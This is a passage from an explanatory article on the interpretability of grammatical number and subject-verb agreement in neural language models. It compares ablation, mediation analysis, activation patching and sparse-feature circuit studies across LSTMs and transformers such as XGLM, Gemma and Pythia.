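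To see whether languages share neurons, they compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects for each structure and language. In XGLM, English and French shared significantly more of these neurons than expected by chance, although most were specific to one language. In multilingual BERT, sharing across languages was rare. They also ran the method on common word pairs, such as "police officer", and on plausible descriptions, such as "red apple". The neurons for these had almost no overlap with the agreement neurons, so the agreement neurons do not simply track which words often occur together.

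Mueller and colleagues then changed growing sets of neurons at once, starting with those that had the strongest effects, to test whether agreement is as sparse in transformers as Lakretz's team had found it in LSTMs. For adjacent subjects and verbs in English, the effect in XGLM peaked when they had changed 16.5% of the neurons. When a relative clause separated the subject and verb, nearly every added batch increased the effect, so most of the network seemed to contribute. This is the reverse of the LSTM, where long-distance agreement was the sparse case.

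In multilingual BERT, a well-chosen subset of neurons had an effect in the hundreds, but the total effect was often close to zero because many other neurons weakly favoured the wrong form and cancelled it out. A model can therefore seem insensitive to agreement in its overall output and still contain neurons that respond strongly to it.

### A number signal in Gemma

Mediation scores show where grammatical number has an effect, but not how it gets from the subject to the verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced that route in Google's Gemma 2B. They used activation patching, which likewise copies a component's value from a run on one sentence into a run on another. They measured the difference between the two verb forms' scores before the model converts them to probabilities. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the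 two probabilities.

They paired sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "executive" or "executives", followed by a relative clause and then "has" or "have". At the last word before the verb, head 7 in layer 13 had by far the largest effect of any attention head. Its output separated singular from plural subjects along a single direction, a fixed weighted combination of the numbers in that output. The head attended broadly to the context rather than mainly to the subject, and the representations of some words in between already encoded the subject's grammatical number in the middle layers.

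A few neurons in the late layers read this signal. The most influential, neuron 2069 in layer 13, is positive for plural subjects, promoting forms such as "are" and "were", and negative for singular subjects, promoting "is" and "has". Unit 815 in the Italian LSTM used the same code, but it also had to hold its value from the subject to the verb, while the neuron in Gemma only has to convert a signal that has just arrived.

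To test whether the signal controls the verb, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction they had found in English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones. The model switched from singular to plural verbs, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. Its other top predictions mostly stayed the same. They found similar heads in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B, though in Gemma 2 2B the intervention fully reversed only the plural predictions. The evidence covers one family of models and two fairly similar languages.

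### Ablation in larger models

Researchers still use ablation. In a study that appeared at a conference in July 2026, Kryvosheieva and colleagues applied it to 67 grammatical phenomena in English and seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, they had 1,000 pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units whose activity differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then set those units to zero and used the other half to check how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

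Accuracy fell by 7.61 points on average, against 1.68 for a random 1% of units. The averages for single models varied widely:

| Model | Average drop in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma | 20.91 |
| Mistral | 12.72 |
| Four other models | 3.92 to 5.54 |
| DeepSeek | 0.76 |

One per cent of the units in these models is roughly 700 to 1,300, about as many as the whole LSTM had. Even so, the average damage was far smaller than the 44 points the LSTM lost on one type of sentence without unit 776. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, and so do the ways the units were selected. Lakretz's team chose units by how much damage removing them caused, whereas Kryvosheieva and colleagues chose them by their activity, which does not necessarily identify the units a model depends on. Other components may also have compensated for the loss, as Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) report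 for attention heads in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*.

The study's main question was whether models use the same units for different phenomena. They did so to some extent for different kinds of agreement. Agreement between subject and verb, between determiner and noun ("these books"), and between a pronoun and the word it refers to ("the girls saw themselves") shared 15% to 23% of their selected units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. Several other categories from grammatical theory showed no such grouping.

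Some of the shared units, however, may respond to unexpected words more generally. In a control experiment, the team replaced nouns or verbs with others that made the sentence odd but still grammatical. The units that responded overlapped by 13.33% with the agreement units, which is close to the lower end of the overlap between kinds of agreement. The team did not test whether the shared units cause correct agreement of every kind and left this for later work.

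Languages also shared agreement units. In the Gemma model, units for Russian overlapped with those for English by 9.99% on average, compared with 2.22% for Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement. This fits the earlier XGLM result, in which some agreement neurons served two languages but most served one.

Agreement may be unusual in having shared components. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, used activation patching to study two other phenomena. They found a localised, shared mechanism for sentences such as "What did the boy see?", in which "what" is the object of a later verb. They found no unified mechanism for words such as "ever", which normally need a negative or similar context.

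### What later studies took from the 2019 paper

The citations show a direct but limited influence on these studies. It is clearest in the test sentences, which Finlayson's team took from Lakretz's team and the multilingual study then used in translation.

| Study | Connection to the 2019 paper | Source of the method |
|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Not cited | Pearl's mediation analysis |
| Finlayson and colleagues | Sentence templates; comparison of short-range and long-range agreement | Vig and colleagues |
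| Mueller, Xia and Linzen | Templates, through Finlayson; the question of sparsity | Vig and Finlayson |
| Ferrando and Costa-jussà | Cited as earlier evidence for agreement neurons | Activation patching; English sentences from Arora and colleagues |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | Cited as earlier work using targeted ablation | A method for finding specialised brain regions, which AlKhamissi and colleagues had adapted to language models |

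Mediation analysis thus reached language models by a separate route. The earlier agreement study that Vig and colleagues do cite is Giulianelli's. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, like Lakretz, borrowed a technique from neuroscience, but a different one.

The best-known research on circuits began with networks that recognise images. In *Zoom In*, published in March 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed finding "meaningful algorithms" by studying the connections between neurons, and researchers at Anthropic later extended this approach to language models. Lakretz and colleagues had already written of a "mechanistic understanding" and a "neural circuit" in 2019, and had traced the weights from unit 1150 to the two number units. The two lines of work share similar aims and vocabulary, but this does not establish that one influenced the other.

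Surveys of the field give Lakretz's 2019 paper a modest place. In their history of causal interpretability, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues trace the first steps to studies from 2017 and 2018, including Giulianelli's, and credit Vig's group with making the approach popular in 2020. They list Lakretz's papers among the probing studies, which they describe as correlational. That description fits the 2019 paper poorly, since it used probes only as a supplement and based its main claim on ablation. Elsewhere in the survey, they cite the paper for sets of neurons that implement linguistic phenomena, and Mueller had described the work as causal in 2022.

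The survey also explains why many researchers have moved away from studying single neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a network can represent a property as a direction across many neurons, as Gemma does with number. A more recent survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Understanding Language Abilities in Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that models reuse mechanisms for some grammatical behaviours, but that these mechanisms are distributed, depend on how often a pattern appears in the training text, and are only partly understood.

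## Is grammatical number stored in a few neurons or spread across many?

The 2019 study found two units that an LSTM needs for long-distance agreement, while the studies of GPT-2 and XGLM found agreement spread over many neurons. This contrast may come partly from real differences between the networks and partly from how researchers looked for and counted neurons.

### Objections to single-unit studies

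Setting a unit to zero can push a network into a state it never normally enters, so the errors that follow may come from general disruption rather than the loss of what the unit stored. Many later studies set a unit to its average value instead. The 2019 study used zero, but its pattern of errors is largely inconsistent with general disruption. Removing unit 776 damaged agreement with plural subjects and largely spared singular ones, while general disruption should have harmed both. In the Italian LSTM, unit 815 also returns to about zero between clauses, so zero is within its normal range. The exact size of the losses is less certain than the units' importance.

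Backup units create the opposite problem. The 2019 search removed one unit at a time, which can miss a function that several units share. This weakens any claim that *only* two units matter, but not the claim that those two do, because the network failed without them despite any backup it had.

A unit can also encode a property that the network doesn't use, as Antverg and Belinkov argued in 2022. Morcos and colleagues reported in 2018 that an image classifier did not necessarily depend on the neurons most selective for one class of image. Neither point counts against the two number units, because Lakretz's team chose them by how much damage removing them caused and only then examined what they stored. But both points apply to unit 1150, the syntax unit, which the team identified from its activity and connections.

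Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated things. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, mention a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both lipstick and wild boars. Ablation shows that agreement depends on unit 776, but it does not rule out that the unit has other functions, so the comparison with a "grandmother cell" goes further than the evidence.

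### Why single units might mean nothing

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt single units. Suppose a network stores two properties of a noun in two units. Unit 1 is 1 for plural and −1 for singular, and unit 2 is 1 for living things and −1 for objects. The network computes a score for the plural verb from unit 1 alone.

Now rotate the two axes by 45 degrees and adjust the output weights to match, so that the score becomes 0.71 times unit 1 plus 0.71 times unit 2:

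| Noun | Original units | Rotated units | Plural score in both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 1 |
| cars | 1, −1 | 1.41, 0 | 1 |
| boy | −1, 1 | −1.41, 0 | −1 |
| car | −1, −1 | 0, −1.41 | −1 |

The two networks behave identically, but no unit in the rotated one stands for number. Its first unit is high for "cars", low for "boy" and zero for the other two nouns. Ablation gives different results too. Setting unit 1 to zero wipes out the score for every noun in the original network, but only for "cars" and "boy" in the rotated one. In general, for any rotation $R$, state $x$ and output weights $w$,

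$$w^\top x=(Rw)^\top(Rx)$$

so a purely linear network gives training no reason to prefer one set of axes over another.

Real networks have nonlinear operations that act on each unit separately, such as an LSTM's gates. Suppose the network has to keep a noun's number but discard whether it names a living thing. In the original version, a gate of 1 keeps unit 1 and a gate of 0 erases unit 2. In the rotated version, both "boys" and "cars" would have to end up as (0.71, 0.71), but a gate only scales its own unit's value, so it cannot turn 0 into 0.71. An LSTM can therefore control number more easily if it stores it in a single unit.

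When they described the Italian models, Lakretz and colleagues speculated that gates push an LSTM towards local storage of simple features such as number. They noted that earlier recurrent networks, which researchers associated with distributed representations, had no such gates, and they called for a direct test of how gating affects what a network learns. The rarity of deeply nested sentences in ordinary text does not seem to explain the sparsity, since a sparse mechanism also emerged in their work with an artificial language full of such sentences.

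Transformers have no memory gates, but their MLPs also contain a step that acts on each unit separately. Solinsky and Pakhomov, citing 2022 work by Elhage and colleagues, note that such steps make a network more likely to concentrate meaning in single neurons but do not eliminate polysemantic ones. Researchers later disputed how strong this effect is for grammatical agreement.

### Features or neurons?

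In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons because neurons are rarely interpretable. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that represent a model's activity as a short list of active features from a large set. Human raters found these features significantly easier to interpret than neurons in Pythia-70M, a small transformer.

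Marks and colleagues looked for the features behind agreement with sentences adapted from Finlayson's, which go back to the 2019 templates. They estimated each feature's effect on the verb, kept the strongest as a circuit, and set everything else to its average value. They then measured the circuit's faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model})-m(\text{nothing})}$$

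Here $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, and "nothing" means every component has its average value. A score of 1 means the circuit preserves the whole preference.

In the feature circuits, about 100 nodes explained most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so for Gemma 2 2B. Explaining half the performance with neurons required about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. The comparison favours features somewhat, because the feature circuits could include error terms, which hold whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that comparing an error term with a neuron is unfair, because an error term is a whole vector and a neuron's activation is a single number. When they removed the error terms from the model's main stream of activity, faithfulness fell sharply.

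In Gemma 2 2B, some features detect a noun's number and stay active until the end of the noun phrase, much as the LSTM's long-range units store the subject's number until the verb.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons had seemed like poor units of analysis because researchers had measured the wrong numbers. An MLP expands its input into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, and then mixes the results into a shorter output. Marks and colleagues had used "neuron" for any single number in the model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinear step came before it. Arora and colleagues measured the results of the nonlinear function, just before the final mixing.

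The MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron's value separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status, but the final mixing can point the output in any direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits built from neuron values before this mixing were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP's outputs.

A better way of ranking neurons closed the remaining gap between neurons and features. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages a neuron's estimated influence over several intermediate values. Arora's team replaced it with relevance patching, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers and needs only one backward pass. With this method, about 100 neurons were enough to control agreement. About 200 gave a nearly perfect faithfulness score, and removing them eliminated nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

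This result answers the argument that information is spread across too many neurons for them to be useful units of analysis, but not the argument that neurons are hard to interpret. A neuron can be critical for agreement and still respond to other things. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to understand easily. Their result also casts doubt on earlier neuron counts, including the finding that larger models spread agreement more widely, because such counts depend on which of a model's internal values a study treats as neurons.

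### How an agreement circuit shrinks during training

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) tracked subject-verb agreement through the training of eleven transformers. These were pythia-1b, with about a billion parameters, and ten versions of the smaller pythia-410m, trained from different random seeds. The test sentences had a phrase between subject and verb, as in "The key to the cabinet".

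Yao and colleagues scored each set of components in two ways. Both start from the agreement gap $G$, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong verb forms:

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{G_{\text{original}}-G_{\text{averaged}}}{G_{\text{original}}}\qquad\text{sufficiency}=\frac{G_{\text{original}}-G_{\text{swapped}}}{G_{\text{original}}-G_{\text{other}}}$$

To test whether the components were necessary, they set them to their average values and measured how much of the gap disappeared. To test whether the components were sufficient, they gave them the values they have when the subject has the other number, and compared the resulting shift with the shift from changing the subject itself ($G_{\text{other}}$). A sufficient set can steer the verb while the rest of the model runs normally, but it may not be able to produce agreement alone.

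The models learned agreement very early. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the ten smaller models had a median accuracy of 96.9%, with a pair of sentences counted as correct only if the model got both right. By the end of training, median accuracy had fallen to 91.7%, while the median gap rose only from 3.35 to 3.39.

The circuit changed much more. At each stage, the team ranked the MLP neurons at the subject and estimated how many it took to reach 50% on both scores:

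| Model | Step 2,000 | Step 18,000 | Step 50,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pythia-410m, seed 0 | 766 | 15 | 14 | 12 |
| seed 1 | 462 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| seed 2 | 345 | 29 | 23 | 48 |
| seed 3 | 491 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| seed 4 | 446 | 160 | 35 | 255 |
| seed 5 | 477 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
| seed 6 | 569 | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| seed 7 | 473 | 17 | 16 | 14 |
| seed 8 | 467 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| seed 9 | 472 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
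| pythia-1b | 555 | 21 | 41 | 31 |

Every model used fewer neurons for agreement at the end of training than at step 2,000, but the decline was not always steady. In seeds 3 and 4, prediction error jumped late in training, and the neuron counts rose sharply at the same points. Seed 4 lost much of its ability to handle agreement and then relearned it. Seed 3 kept its ability but had switched to different neurons by the end, as none of the 12 it used at step 50,000 were among the final 30. The counts for seeds 2 and 9 also rose again, without any such disruption.

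The attention heads that carry number to the verb also changed. In pythia-1b, two heads in layer 15 carried most of this information at first, but by step 18,000 head 7 in layer 13 had become the most important. The most important head changed in six of the ten smaller models. Yao and colleagues do not know why circuits shrink and move, but they suggest that the early, diffuse circuit serves as a scaffold for a more specialised one.

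### Eighteen neurons and an attention head

Yao and colleagues then built a small circuit for the fully trained pythia-1b, which has 131,072 MLP neurons. They started with 21 candidates, some of them picked by hand, and removed the three that mattered least. The final circuit has three parts:

- Ten neurons at the subject, which are strongly active for plural nouns and close to zero for singular nouns and other words.
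- Head 7 in layer 13, which carries the number to the last word before the verb.
- Eight neurons at that last word, of which three favour the correct verb form and five oppose it.

The intact model's gap was 3.48. Setting the whole circuit to its average values reduced the gap to 0.76, so the circuit's necessity was (3.48 − 0.76)/3.48, or 78%. Swapping in the circuit's values for the other subject moved the gap to −2.29. Changing the subject itself moved it to −3.48, so the circuit's sufficiency was 83%.

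The circuit also worked on sentences not used to find it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, necessity was 73% and sufficiency 82%, and the scores were similar for relative clauses. But adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", cut sufficiency to 42%. The neurons at the last word may therefore work only when that word is a noun. The LSTM's two units, by contrast, carried number across a phrase with or without an adverb after it.

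The circuit is only part of the model's mechanism for agreement. Another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry number. The team left out the first layer's MLP, which may create the number signal, because removing it damaged the model's predictions too broadly.

Even in this sparse circuit, nearly all of the head's effect on agreement came through one direction in its 256-dimensional output, as with the number signal in Gemma. Pythia-1b can therefore concentrate grammatical number in a few neurons at one stage and carry it in a combination of units at the next.

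### Plural as the marked form

The ten subject neurons respond to plural nouns and have no singular counterparts in the circuit. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a similar imbalance with sparse autoencoders. Across Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, all but one of the input word vector features that influenced the verb marked the plural. They conclude that these models mostly represent singular as the absence of plural, which fits the singular default in the recurrent layers of the English LSTM.

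To measure a feature's effect, they gave it the value it has for the noun's other form and recorded how far the model's preference moved towards the other verb form, averaged over many verbs. These are the results for the strongest feature in each model, on sentences such as "The men that the dog bites":

| Model | Removing the plural feature | Adding the plural feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 64% | 21% |
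| Gemma 2 2B | 56% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 69% |

Removing the plural had the larger effect in Pythia and Gemma, but not in Llama. The plural was also spread across several features in Pythia-70M. One responded mainly to people and organisations, another to objects, and a third to words connected with art and religion. Each larger model had one dominant plural feature and a few weaker ones. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders sometimes split one feature into several, so the number of features may depend as much on the autoencoder as on the model.

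They also found that a feature can change the verb without being part of the model's normal agreement mechanism. Increasing one feature's activation in Pythia-70M reliably produced plural verbs after a relative clause. In unaltered sentences, however, that feature tracked the number of the noun inside the clause, so the model was not using it to match the verb to the main subject.

### Why the counts cannot be compared directly

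| Count | Model | Method | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 1,300 units | English LSTM | Set each unit to zero in turn | Accuracy falls towards chance when an attractor intervenes |
| About 100 MLP neurons | Llama 3.1 8B | Rank neurons by estimated influence and set the rest to their averages | Enough to control the verb; about 200 for nearly perfect scores |
| 18 MLP neurons and one attention head | pythia-1b | Rank neurons, add some by hand, then prune | None set in advance; 78% necessary and 83% sufficient |

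The LSTM and transformer counts are not directly comparable, although 2 out of 1,300 units (about 0.15%) is roughly ten times the share of 18 out of 131,072 (about 0.014%). The LSTM count includes only units that cause severe damage when removed individually. It leaves out the short-range units and the syntax units, which, in the 2019 study, had a visible effect only when removed in groups. The transformer counts are for sets of neurons that work together, and no single neuron in a set has to be indispensable.

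The studies also differ in what they count. An LSTM unit carries its value from word to word, and Lakretz's team switched each unit off for the whole sentence. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two word positions as two, and Yao and colleagues intervene on each neuron at one chosen position. The pythia-1b circuit also includes an attention head that by itself scores 67% for necessity and 68% for sufficiency, so the 18 neurons alone do not account for the circuit's scores.

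Even within pythia-1b, the number of neurons needed depends on whether the circuit includes the attention head. Without the head, it takes about 31 neurons at the subject to reach 50% on both scores. The circuit with the head has only ten neurons there and scores much higher.
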